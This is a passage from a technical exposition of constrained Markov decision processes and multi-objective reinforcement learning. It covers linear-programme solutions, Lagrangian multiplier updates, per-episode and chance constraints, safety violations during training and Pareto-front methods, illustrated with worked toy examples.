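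maximise z₁ subject to zᵢ ≥ τᵢ for i = 2, …, K.

Miryoosefi and colleagues credit the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, but *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991), for example, had already studied one version of the problem. Most of this literature puts ceilings on costs, and negating the costs turns these ceilings into floors on rewards.

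### A linear programme over occupancy measures

When the designer knows the whole model, a CMDP reduces to a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the occupancy shares φ(x, u), the fractions of time the agent spends in state x taking action u. For long-run averages, the programme is to

maximise Σ φ(x, u) · r₁(x, u)

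subject to

- Σ φ(x, u) · rᵢ(x, u) ≥ τᵢ for each floor;
- Σᵤ φ(y, u) = Σ φ(x, u) · P(y | x, u) for each state y, where P(y | x, u) is the probability of moving from x to y after action u;
- φ(x, u) ≥ 0, with all the shares adding up to 1.

The second of these is the flow condition. A solution φ gives a policy that takes action u in state x with probability φ(x, u) / Σᵤ′ φ(x, u′). For discounted returns, the shares give later steps less weight, and the right-hand side of the flow condition becomes (1 − γ) times the probability of starting in y, plus γ times the original expression.

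The approach also extends beyond finite models. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* derives such a programme for discounted problems with countably many states. This programme has infinitely many unknowns, so a computer can only solve approximations of it. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that the programme's value equals the constrained optimum for undiscounted total costs, even when some costs are negative.

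The toy case has only one state, so the unknowns are the shares of A, B and C. If the second return must be at least 4, the programme maximises 10φ_A + 4φ_C subject to 10φ_B + 4φ_C ≥ 4. The solution is φ_A = 0.6 and φ_B = 0.4, which again gives (6, 4).

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An agent with floors may need to randomise, which an agent with a single reward never does. A linear programme of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where there are at most as many non-zero unknowns as independent conditions (leaving aside the requirement that shares are not negative). If the agent keeps visiting all n states, the flow conditions and the condition that shares sum to one amount to n independent equations. Without floors, at most n shares are therefore non-zero, or one action per state. Each floor allows one more non-zero share, so the agent may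 mix actions in some states. A floor that cuts through the polytope of possible shares creates new corners partway along the polytope's edges, where no deterministic policy lies.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with m constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most m states if every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent group of states. For discounted returns with m constraints, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic policy does.

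The queue that Mannor and Shimkin used as a test has one constraint, a limit on the average service rate, and they note that some optimal policy randomises at most once. We can work out where. For a limit of 0.65, the agent should serve fast whenever a message is waiting. When the queue is empty, it should choose the fast rate one time in nine and the slow rate otherwise. This uses up the limit exactly and earns 4.21 per step. The exact optima for all three limits, next to the learned estimates from their experiment, are:

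| Limit on average service rate | Exact best reward | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.29 | 4.02 |
| 0.65 | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| 0.55 | 3.47 | 3.45 |

The learner was nearly right under the tightest limit and about 6 to 7 per cent too low under the other two.

A mixed policy reaches the same expected values for the 0.65 limit. At the start of each run, it picks one of two policies and keeps it throughout. With probability 1/12 it picks the policy that serves fast in every state, and otherwise it picks the one that serves slowly only when the queue is empty. One run in twelve therefore has a service rate of 0.8, above the limit. The policy that randomises again each time the queue is empty keeps to the limit in practically every long run.

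### From floors to a CMDP and back

A target-set problem with floors is a CMDP with nothing to maximise. One can set the main reward to zero and ask for any solution. It is often more useful to maximise the margin t by which the agent clears its worst floor:

maximise t subject to zᵢ ≥ τᵢ + t for every i.

This is still a linear programme, and the floors are feasible exactly when the best t is zero or more. In the toy case, the best t is 1 for floors of (4, 4) and −1 for floors of (6, 6), both reached at (5, 5).

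Conversely, a CMDP can be solved by searching for the highest floor on the main reward that is feasible together with the other floors. For example, with a floor of 4 on the second return, a binary search between 0 and 10 first tests a floor of 5 on the first return, which is feasible. The next two floors it tests, 7.5 and 6.25, are infeasible, but 5.625 is feasible. The search converges to 6, and after ten tests the remaining range is about 0.01 wide.

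Each test is a separate learning problem, but Miryoosefi and colleagues point out that only the thresholds change between tests, so the agent can store the policies it has found, along with their estimated returns, and reuse them. Tests near the optimum are delicate because a learner that has run for a long time without success can only declare the floors "empirically infeasible", and if it gives up too early, the search settles on too low a value.

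Mannor and Shimkin avoid separate tests by working with a nested family of target sets, one for each possible floor on the main reward. The weight test from Blackwell's theorem shows which of them are out of reach. If V(w) stands for the largest achievable w · z, solving the test V(w) ≥ w · τ for τ₁ gives

highest feasible τ₁ = the minimum, over weights with w₁ > 0, of [V(w) − w₂τ₂ − … − w_Kτ_K] / w₁.

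Each set of weights gives an upper limit on the main reward, and the lowest limit is the optimum under the floors. In the toy case with τ₂ = 4, the limit is 8.67 for weights of (¾, ¼), 18 for (¼, ¾), and (5 − 2)/½ = 6 for (½, ½), which is the optimum.

The many-directions algorithm estimates V for each direction and steers towards the target set with the highest floor that the estimates allow. It occasionally picks a direction at random so that every estimate keeps improving. For any tolerance ε, the average main reward is eventually within ε of the best guaranteed value and each constraint holds to within ε, even against an opponent.

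The formula also helps to explain why two of the queue estimates were too low. Using only ten directions can make an estimate too high but not too low, since a minimum over fewer weights is never lower. The learners must therefore have underestimated V itself.

### Learning the multipliers

Most learning methods for CMDPs put a price on each floor. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(z, λ) = z₁ + λ₂(z₂ − τ₂) + … + λ_K(z_K − τ_K),

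where the Lagrange multipliers λᵢ are zero or more. For fixed multipliers, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single reward r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_Kr_K, as the floors contribute only a constant. Learning then alternates between two steps:

1. Train or choose a policy for the current weighted reward and measure its return vector z.
2. Change each multiplier to max(0, λᵢ + η(τᵢ − zᵢ)), where η is a small step size. The price goes up if the return is below its floor and down if it is above.

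In the toy case, the floor on the second return is 4, η is 0.1 and the multiplier λ starts at 0.1. A's weighted reward is 10, B's is 10λ and C's is 4 + 4λ, so A is best when λ is below 1 and B is best when λ is above 1.

| Episode | Multiplier | Action | Second return | New multiplier | Average return so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | A | 0 | 0.5 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0.9 | (10, 0) |
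| 3 | 0.9 | A | 0 | 1.3 | (10, 0) |
| 4 | 1.3 | B | 10 | 0.7 | (7.5, 2.5) |
| 5 | 0.7 | A | 0 | 1.1 | (8, 2) |
| 6 | 1.1 | B | 10 | 0.5 | (6.67, 3.33) |

The multiplier is now back at 0.5, and the pattern A, A, B, A, B repeats for ever. The agent plays A 60 per cent of the time, so its average return approaches (6, 4). At any moment it is playing either A or B, and neither is the right policy by itself. A fixed multiplier of 1 wouldn't help, because A and B would then tie.

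The update rule also limits how far the average return can fall below its floor over T episodes. Because the max can only make the multiplier larger, the average of τᵢ − zᵢ is at most the total increase in λᵢ divided by ηT. In this run, the multiplier never exceeds 1.3, so the average second return is at most 12/T below its floor.

The Lagrangian method is similar to Blackwell's steering. If the multipliers start at zero and never need clipping to stay nonnegative, each equals ηT times the current shortfall of the corresponding average return, so they have the same proportions as Blackwell's steering weights. The main difference is that the Lagrangian method also includes the main reward, with a fixed weight of 1, while pure steering leaves it out.

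### Two early deep-learning versions

Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2019, applies this scheme to neural-network policies. As Miryoosefi and colleagues describe it, RCPO keeps a vector of multipliers and uses it to build the reward for an actor-critic learner. The multipliers change more slowly than the policy, so the reward stays nearly constant while the policy learns. The method is guaranteed to converge to a fixed point, where neither the policy nor the multipliers change, but this is a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy that meets the constraints. On a small grid world, Miryoosefi and colleagues' target-set method satisfied the safety constraint and reached a similar reward to RCPO with a similar number of samples.

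Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues (2017), is meant to keep the constraints approximately satisfied during learning as well as at the end. At each update, it predicts how a small change to the policy would affect the main return and the constrained ones. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted main return that meets the constraints and stays close to the current policy. Suppose the agent in the toy case starts by playing A 30 per cent of the time and can change this by at most 20 points per update. It moves to 50 per cent and then to 60, where it stops because playing A more often would take the second return below 4. The prediction is exact in this case, but with a neural network it is only a local approximation, so an update can still break a constraint.

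### Room to spare, and what happens without it

Let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach for given multipliers λ. For a policy that meets the floors, the added terms in L are zero or positive, so D(λ) is never below the constrained optimum. Strong duality means that the lowest value of D(λ) equals this optimum. D(λ) is Mannor and Shimkin's upper limit with w₁ set to 1 and the other weights set to the multipliers, so the two methods minimise the same function.

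In a finite CMDP, strong duality follows from the theory of linear programmes whenever the floors are feasible. For countable state spaces, Altman found no gap between the linear programme and its dual under suitable conditions. The analyses of many learning algorithms also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to clear every floor by a margin ε > 0.

This margin keeps the prices finite. Suppose a policy with return vector z⁰ clears every floor by at least ε, and let p* be the constrained optimum. At optimal multipliers, D = p*, and D is at least the value of L for z⁰, so

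p* ≥ z⁰₁ + ε · (λ₂ + … + λ_K),

and the multipliers add up to at most (p* − z⁰₁)/ε. In the toy case, B clears the floor of 4 by 6 and earns nothing on the first objective, so the multiplier is at most (6 − 0)/6 = 1, which is exactly its optimal value. If we raise the floor to 10, only B meets it and the margin disappears. Strong duality still holds, but every multiplier from 1 upwards is now optimal, and nothing stops a learner's multiplier from drifting upwards.

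If the floors are infeasible, the multipliers grow without limit. Let s be the vector of shortfalls at the achievable point closest to the target set that the floors define. Then s · (τ − z) ≥ ‖s‖² for every achievable z, as shown in the proof of the weight test. Each update therefore increases s · λ by at least η‖s‖², whatever policy the agent chooses. In the toy case, with floors of (6, 6), a multiplier on each and η = 0.1, the sum of the multipliers rises by at least 0.2 per episode, because the floors add up to 12 and the returns to at most 10. After 1,000 episodes, the sum is at least 200. A third reward to maximise would still have a weight of 1, so it would hardly influence the agent.

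### Relaxing floors that conflict

A steadily rising multiplier is a useful warning that the floors may conflict, but the agent still needs something sensible to do. One remedy is to cap each multiplier at some value c. This amounts to maximising

z₁ − c · (s₂ + … + s_K),

so the agent may miss a floor but pays c for each unit of shortfall. The cap has to be high enough. With a floor of 4 on the second return, a cap of 2 still gives (6, 4), because each unit of shortfall earns 1 and costs 2. A cap of 0.5 gives (10, 0), as if there were no floor. If the floor is an impossible 12, a cap of 2 sends the agent to (0, 10), which is as close as it can get.

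A penalty on the squared shortfall, (c/2)s², spreads the misses more evenly over several floors, but it also relaxes floors that the agent could have met. With c = 1 and a floor of 4, the agent ends up at (7, 3). Resilient constrained reinforcement learning methods build on the same trade-off. They make the size of each relaxation part of the learning problem and penalise it, so that the largest relaxations go to the floors that would most reduce the main objective if kept.

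Yu and colleagues use a form of cap in an algorithm that minimises a cost while the average return approaches a target set. The agent keeps two vectors of length at most 1, one for the target set and one for the cost. It multiplies the first by a fixed number ρ and adds the second, so the weight on the constraints never exceeds ρ. To choose ρ, they replace Slater's condition with the requirement that the boundaries of the target set and the achievable set are not tangent where they cross. The closer the boundaries are to being tangent, the larger ρ has to be.

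In the toy case with a floor of 4, the outward directions of the two boundaries are 135 degrees apart, which gives a ρ of about 2.83, well above the multiplier of 1 required for the floor. With a floor of 10, the two sets only touch, so no finite ρ satisfies the condition, and Slater's margin is also zero. The designer therefore has to know something about the achievable set in advance, or choose a large ρ and accept a weaker guarantee on the cost, since that bound grows in proportion to ρ.

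### Several constraints at once

Theoretical bounds give some idea of how the difficulty grows with the number of objectives, K. Yu and colleagues compare bounds for finite problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's total constraint violation is at most K · √(H³SAN) when K is at most S. An earlier algorithm in their comparison, by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, has a bound of √(K · H⁴S²AN). The new bound grows faster with K but more slowly with S, and is smaller when K is less than HS. Both are worst-case bounds for small tabular problems, so they are of little use for predicting which method works better with a neural network.

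In Misra and colleagues' experiment with a heated room, the constrained baseline ended about five times as far from the target set as steering did. Nearly all of the baseline's distance came from comfort, the reward it was maximising, while it used less than half of its humidity allowance.

This pattern looks more like unfinished learning than a flaw in the constrained formulation. A fully trained constrained agent would probably have used the spare humidity allowance to improve comfort. The constrained method's standard error over the 12 runs was also six times that of steering, so some of its runs probably went much worse than others. Slowly adapting multipliers are a plausible cause, since the agent made only 180 policy updates in 180 days. The result is evidence that steering can learn faster on this kind of task, but it comes from one simulated room and one constrained algorithm.

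### Haviv's objection

Moshe Haviv raised a more basic objection in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve MDPs, relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Haviv showed that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem can violate this principle. He considered a multichain problem, in which the process can become permanently confined to one of several groups of states, with constraints on the expected share of time spent in certain states.

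*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) goes through his example. The agent makes one decision, choosing between actions a and b in a state y. If it chose b, the process would spend on average 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15 per cent of its time in the restricted states, which is over the limit, so the best policy from the start chooses a. But a is not the best choice for an agent that starts in y and faces the same limit.

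A version of the toy case shows the same thing. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms for good. In the left room, every action gives (10, 0). In the right room, the agent can choose between A, B and C. The floor on the expected second return is 4. Since the left room contributes nothing to it, the right room must yield at least 8. The agent does this best by playing A 20 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an expected return of (2, 8). Over both rooms, the expected return is (6, 4). An agent that started in the right room with the same floor would choose (6, 4) there. The agent sent there by the coin therefore gives up 4 units of the first reward to make up for the left room, which it cannot reach.

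The 2011 paper argues in response that the rest of the plan is optimal for a problem with a modified constraint at each state the agent can reach, and that Bellman's principle never required it to be optimal for the original problem. In the two-room case, the floor is 8 in the right room and 0 in the left one, and (2, 8) is the best return under a floor of 8. This preserves the principle, but the agent can't work out the correct floor for a room by looking at that room alone.

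Haviv's remedy is to require the constraint to hold on each sample path, meaning in every run of the process except a set with probability zero. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, applies a requirement of this type to discounted losses and shows that it leads to a standard MDP, which dynamic programming can solve. However, sample-path constraints change the problem, and in the two-room case the new problem has no solution because the left room can never meet the floor of 4.

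The objection matters more for some tasks than others. If every policy keeps the process in a single recurrent group of states, long-run averages don't depend on the starting state, and the constraint means the same thing in every state. Misra and colleagues cite Haviv as a reason to avoid CMDPs, but their assumptions guarantee that the system keeps returning to one region, which rules out his kind of example. The problem comes from placing a floor on an average over mutually exclusive futures. Target sets can have the same problem, so the objection is not in itself a reason to prefer them to CMDPs. With floors of (6, 4) on the expected return and nothing to maximise, the two-room agent must still aim for (2, 8) in the right room.

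### What singling out one reward gains and loses

The main benefit to the designer is getting the highest return on the most important reward that the floors allow. Each multiplier is the rate at which that return falls as the corresponding floor rises. In the toy case, the multiplier of 1 means that raising the floor on the second return from 4 to 5 would lower the first return by 1. If a multiplier is very high, the designer may decide that its floor is not worth keeping.

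The solution usually has no safety margin, though. At (6, 4), the second return is exactly at its floor, so any error in the estimates can push it below. In Mannor and Shimkin's queue experiments, the average typically moved to the corner of the target set and then fluctuated around it. An agent that maximises its worst margin would choose (5, 5), giving up 1 unit of the first reward for 1 unit of slack. A designer can get a similar effect in a CMDP by setting the floors slightly higher than necessary.

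The choice of which reward to maximise also matters. With floors of 4 on both returns, maximising the first gives (6, 4) and maximising the second gives (4, 6). If a designer cares about both equally, neither choice reflects that. No level of the maximised reward counts as enough, so the agent keeps increasing it as far as the floors allow. This is desirable when the reward measures the right thing, but when it is only a rough proxy, maximising it brings back the danger that led Dima and colleagues to prefer aspiration sets. The floors protect only the quantities the designer thought to include.

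## Floors on the average, on each episode and during training

The floors considered so far apply to expected returns, which say little about any single episode. A delivery robot can keep its collisions below a limit on average over a thousand trips and still have one disastrous trip. A designer who sets a floor could mean any of four things:

- The expected return must reach the floor.
- The return of an episode must reach the floor with a given probability, such as 95 per cent.
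- The return must reach the floor in every episode.
- The agent must respect one of these requirements while it is still learning, and not only afterwards.

The toy case with floors of (4, 4) separates the first three:

| Policy | Average return | Episodes meeting the first floor | Episodes meeting the second floor | Episodes meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B by a fair coin | (5, 5) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
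| 10% A, 90% C | (4.6, 3.6) | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% A, 5% B, 90% C | (4.1, 4.1) | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fair coin meets both floors on average but falls below one of them in every episode. Playing A 10 per cent of the time and C otherwise meets both floors in nine episodes out of ten, but its average second return is below the floor. So meeting the floors on average doesn't imply meeting them in most episodes, or vice versa. Meeting them in every episode, as C does, implies both.

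It also matters whether the probability applies to each floor separately or to all of them together. If each of K floors fails in at most a fraction δ of episodes, then at most a fraction Kδ of episodes have any failure. With the fair coin, each floor holds half the time, but the two never hold together.

No target set of return vectors can express a requirement on single episodes. Suppose the agent had a fourth action, D, that always gave (5, 5). D and the fair coin would have the same return vector, but D would meet both floors in every episode and the coin never would. Steering and the Lagrangian method, as described so far, work only with averages, so they can't distinguish D from the coin.

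### Checking floors on expected returns

Floors on expected reward are the easiest to check. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, showed that for discounted rewards the agent needs no memory beyond the current state, though it may have to randomise its actions. Their method reduces the achievability query to a linear programme, so the time it takes grows polynomially with the size of the process.

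*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a polynomial-time method for floors on the probabilities of events, such as a server eventually answering every request from each of two clients. An event's probability is the expected value of a reward that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so these are also floors on expected reward. If each event is reaching a state that the process never leaves, the agent again needs no memory. For more general events, it may need both memory and randomisation. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must have some chance of returning to one place forever, and some chance of leaving it to visit another place forever. An agent without memory that leaves with a fixed probability at each visit is certain to leave eventually. An agent with memory can meet both requirements by tossing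 a coin on the first visit and remembering the result.

Forbidding randomisation makes the problem harder. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) show that if the policy must be deterministic and memoryless, the achievability query is NP-complete even for two objectives, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Without randomisation, the achievable set consists of separate points instead of a convex region, and the number of points can grow exponentially with the number of states.

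*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2017) calls the two readings of a floor on long-run averages the expectation semantics and the satisfaction semantics. The first concerns the average over all runs, and the second the probability that a single run's long-run average meets the floors. *Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for both. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011), finite memory is enough for expectations, but satisfaction can require infinite memory.

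Suppose one room gives a reward of (10, 0) per step, another gives (0, 10), and moving between them takes one step that gives no reward. To meet floors of (5, 5) on the expected average, the agent can choose a room by tossing a coin and stay there forever. To meet the same floors in every run, it has to keep moving back and forth, making each stay longer than the last so that the share of steps spent moving shrinks to zero. This requires counting without limit, so an agent with finite memory, or none, can get as close to (5, 5) as the designer likes but never reach it, which is usually good enough for an engineer.

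### Floors that hold in a given share of episodes

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study requirements of the form

P(return on objective i ≥ τᵢ) ≥ αᵢ for every i.

One example query requires a vehicle to arrive within a time limit in 95 per cent of cases and to keep its fuel use below a threshold in half of them. The probabilities apply to each objective separately, so the quick journeys need not be the economical ones. Such queries can force the agent to randomise. In the toy case, if each return must reach 10 in at least half of the episodes, the agent has to choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin.

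The difficulty depends heavily on how the rewards add up:

| Return | Time needed to answer the query | Memory the policy may need |
|---|---|---|
| Total of non-negative costs until a goal | Polynomial in the size of the process, exponential in the size of the query | Exponential |
| Total of both gains and losses | No algorithm can answer every case | – |
| Long-run average | Polynomial in the size of the process, exponential in the size of the query | Infinite, or exponential if the floors may slip by a small ε |
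| Discounted total | Unknown for exact answers; for approximate ones, polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of constraints | Exponential, for approximate answers |

Exponential growth in the number of constraints is less of a problem than exponential growth in the number of states would be, because a typical query has only a few constraints while the process may have millions of states. But checking whether even a single constraint on a total cost can be met is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

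When totals can go down as well as up, Randour and colleagues use four running totals to imitate the counters of a simple computer. An algorithm that could answer every such query could also tell whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible. For discounted totals, nobody has found a method that can always tell whether an agent that adds either 0 or 1 at each step can make the total exactly t. A floor of t on the total and a floor of −t on its negative together require the total to be exactly t, so a method for checking floors would have to solve this problem. The approximate algorithm therefore answers yes or no, or "unknown" when the floors are very close to the limit of what is possible. This matters little in practice, since nobody knows a robot's rewards to that precision.

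### Putting the remaining budget into the state

To meet a floor in a particular episode, an agent has to consider what it has earned so far. Suppose chance moves first and gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. The agent then plays A, B or C once, and the floors on the total are (8, 8). An agent that knows the running total can choose whichever of A and B supplies the missing reward and finish with (10, 10) every time. An agent without that information succeeds at most half the time, because A and B each work after only one of the two openings and C always leaves one total at 4.

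Randour and colleagues' algorithm for non-negative costs makes the running totals part of the state. If the costs are whole numbers and the highest threshold is v, each total needs only the values from 0 to v + 1, because every total above v breaks the limit and can be stored as v + 1. With d kinds of cost, the number of states grows by a factor of up to (v + 2)ᵈ. A process with 1,000 states, two costs and a threshold of 50 grows to about 2.7 million states, and a third cost raises this to about 141 million. In the enlarged process, keeping within a limit means reaching a known set of states. The probability of reaching that set is an expected value, so the percentile query becomes an achievability query of the kind Etessami and colleagues solved.

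Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same idea with neural networks, for a ceiling that must hold in every episode. The agent starts with a safety budget z₀ = d and pays a non-negative safety cost l at each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ)/γ.

With γ = 1, a budget of 10 and costs of 4 and 3, the agent has 6 left after the first step and 3 after the second. With γ below 1, the division rescales the remaining budget to the current step. The agent observes z along with the ordinary state. It incurs its normal task cost while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, a penalty n replaces that cost at every step.

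Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1 and has the lowest expected task cost of any policy that does so. With a finite penalty, Bellman's equation holds in the enlarged state under mild conditions, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply. The enlarged state removes the difficulty Haviv pointed out, because z records how much of the budget has already been used.

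The penalty enforces the floor only if it is large enough. In the toy case, suppose the agent maximises the first return but loses n whenever the second is below 4. A is then worth 10 − n and C is worth 4, so the agent breaks the floor unless n is at least 6. In Sootla and colleagues' experiments on balancing a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

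They evaluated policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every episode when it was added to the state, while Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. Even 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent, so the test can't confirm the theorem's claim that the budget holds with probability one. On the double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO met their limit on average by staying below it from some starting positions while exceeding it from others. In a harder navigation task, even the new method exceeded the budget in a few episodes, and its average task performance was worse than that of the Lagrangian method and CPO.

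The approach needs non-negative costs, since only then does an overspent budget stay overspent. If a reward's running total can fall as well as rise, the agent can't be sure it will meet the floor until the episode ends. Sootla and colleagues treat only one constraint, and each extra one would add a dimension to the state. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a budget must hold at all times, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so adding the budget to the state doesn't make planning easy. If the agent may exceed the budget slightly, by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, rounding the running totals gives a polynomial-time method for a broad class of costs.

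### Chance, tail risk and either/or requirements

A chance constraint requires a floor to hold with a given probability, so a percentile query is a set of chance constraints. Chance constraints let the designer trade reliability against reward. Suppose the agent maximises the first return with a floor of 4 on the second. If the floor applies to the average, the best first return is 6. If the floor must hold in 90 per cent of episodes, the agent plays A 10 per cent of the time and C otherwise, which gives a first return of 4.6. If it must hold in every episode, the best first return is 4.

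But a chance constraint ignores how badly the failures turn out. If B gave −100 on the first objective instead of 0, the mix of 5% A, 5% B and 90% C would still meet both floors in 90 per cent of episodes. A tail-risk constraint takes the size of the failures into account. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which for a return X is the average over the worst fraction β of episodes:

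CVaR(X) = the maximum, over all numbers ν, of ν − E[max(0, ν − X)]/β.

For that mix and β = 10%, the worst tenth of first returns is half 0s and half 4s, so the CVaR is 2. With the loss of 100 in place of the 0s, the CVaR would be −48.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains simulated robots with such constraints, for example on the highest velocities a robot reaches. Its method adjusts ν and a Lagrange multiplier along with the policy, and the guarantee is for a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. In Sootla and colleagues' comparison, a tail-risk constraint failed on a robot-arm task. The constraint did better on two navigation tasks, but a significant number of episodes still exceeded the budget.

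Tail-risk floors also break the convexity that steering depends on. For example, a floor might require the worst 20 per cent of first returns to average at least 4. C meets this floor with exactly 4. Playing A 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise also meets it, because the worst fifth of episodes is half zeros and half tens, which average 5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between these two policies, zeros make up 5 per cent of all episodes and fours make up half, so the worst fifth averages only 3 and the mixture fails the floor. For any fixed ν, the formula is an ordinary expected return, and the policies that meet the floor form a convex set. Convexity fails when ν can differ between policies, because C needs ν = 4 here while the other policy needs a ν of at least 8.

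The same problem is easier to see with either/or requirements. Suppose expected returns are acceptable if they meet floors of either (8, 0) or (0, 8). A and B are both acceptable, but alternating between them gives (5, 5), which isn't. Blackwell's proof needs a half-space that touches the target set and contains all of it, but no such half-space exists at some of this set's boundary points. A test with weighted sums can't detect that (5, 5) fails, because it treats the gap between the two regions as part of the target. Randour and colleagues handle such queries by solving each alternative separately, which is simple for two alternatives but takes a lot of computation when several either/or requirements combine.

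The "or" has a different effect when it applies to each episode rather than to the average. If every episode must reach 8 on one objective or the other, choosing between A and B with a fair coin always succeeds. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for each successful episode, the requirement becomes a floor on one expected return, however irregular the set of acceptable outcomes. Designers face a related choice when they score return vectors with a utility function, because they can apply it to the average or to each episode.

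### What happens while the agent is learning

An acceptable final policy does not imply acceptable behaviour during training. Sauté RL, for instance, offers no protection against violations while the agent learns. Nor does a good average over training mean that the last policy is acceptable. Writing z(k) for the expected return of the policy in episode k, and τ for its floor, researchers measure the total violation over K episodes in two ways:

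- soft violation = max(0, Σ (τ − z(k)));
- hard violation = Σ max(0, τ − z(k)).

Under soft violation, a surplus in one episode offsets a shortfall in another. In the earlier Lagrangian run, the soft violation never exceeds 12. But the agent plays A in three out of five episodes, and each A falls 4 short of the floor. The hard violation therefore grows by 2.4 per episode on average, reaching about 2,400 after 1,000 episodes. The guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies in the run, not the last policy alone.

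Exploration adds further violations. The algorithm in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) executes versions of its returned policies that mix in a share of random actions. The paper bounds the soft violation of the returned and executed policies separately. The extra violation from execution is at most proportional to the share of random actions, summed over all episodes.

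*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a bound on hard violation that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound is about ten times as large in total and a tenth as large per episode. The algorithm changes its equivalent of the multiplier update so that estimated violations raise the multiplier but surpluses don't lower it. In the toy run, such a rule would raise the multiplier to 1.3 and leave it there, and the agent would play B for ever. To do better, the agent has to randomise within each episode, for example with 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B.

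Some algorithms avoid violations from the first episode, but they need to start with a policy known to be safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes exploration with a policy whose expected cost is below the limit, giving that policy enough weight to offset the worst exploration could do. In the toy case, an agent that knows B gives 10 on the second objective can play B 40 per cent of the time and explore otherwise. Even if exploration yields nothing, its expected second return is 4. If it knew only C, which is exactly at the floor, it could not explore without risking a violation. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) also needs a margin like B's to satisfy the limits in every round.

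"Every episode" still refers to the expected return of that episode's policy. If the exploring agent tries A every time, 60 per cent of its episodes have a second return of zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) measures violations at each step, so a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another, but it allows violations during exploration and bounds only their total. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) handles strict constraints by learning under a slightly tighter limit, so that estimation errors use up the margin before they breach the real limit.

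The choice of measure affects how methods compare. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tests a selection method on a quadrotor and a building, averaging over ten runs. It measures regret as the reward lost relative to the best policy within the budget, and reports a final cumulative regret of 57 for the new method, 94 for a primal-dual method and 88 for another constrained baseline. The new method also had much lower hard violation. The baselines had lower regret early on because their constraint weights started at zero, which led them to exceed the budget, and only by exceeding it can a method beat the best permitted policy.

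The baselines' later regret may partly reflect that poor starting weight, which a designer could change. The regret measure also excludes any episode's gain over the best permitted policy, so the baselines' early gains do not offset their later losses. This is reasonable if the budget is a real safety limit, but the gap might be smaller if the budget only had to hold on average.

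## Pareto-front methods and thresholds applied in order of priority

Steering and constrained methods require the designer to choose floors in advance, which isn't always possible. City planners may want quick bus journeys and little pollution, for example, without knowing how much extra pollution they would accept to make a journey five minutes shorter. With Pareto-front methods, the agent first learns many policies, none of which dominates another, and someone picks one after seeing what each achieves.

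*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes two situations that call for a set of policies instead of a single one. In the first, the right weights become known only after learning. For example, a transport operator might pay for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. If planning takes too long to repeat every day, the operator can prepare a set that contains the best policy for every possible price. In the second, the users can never state their preferences exactly, perhaps because they are a committee or because one of the harms, such as a spoilt view, is hard to quantify. They choose from the available policies instead, which people find easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

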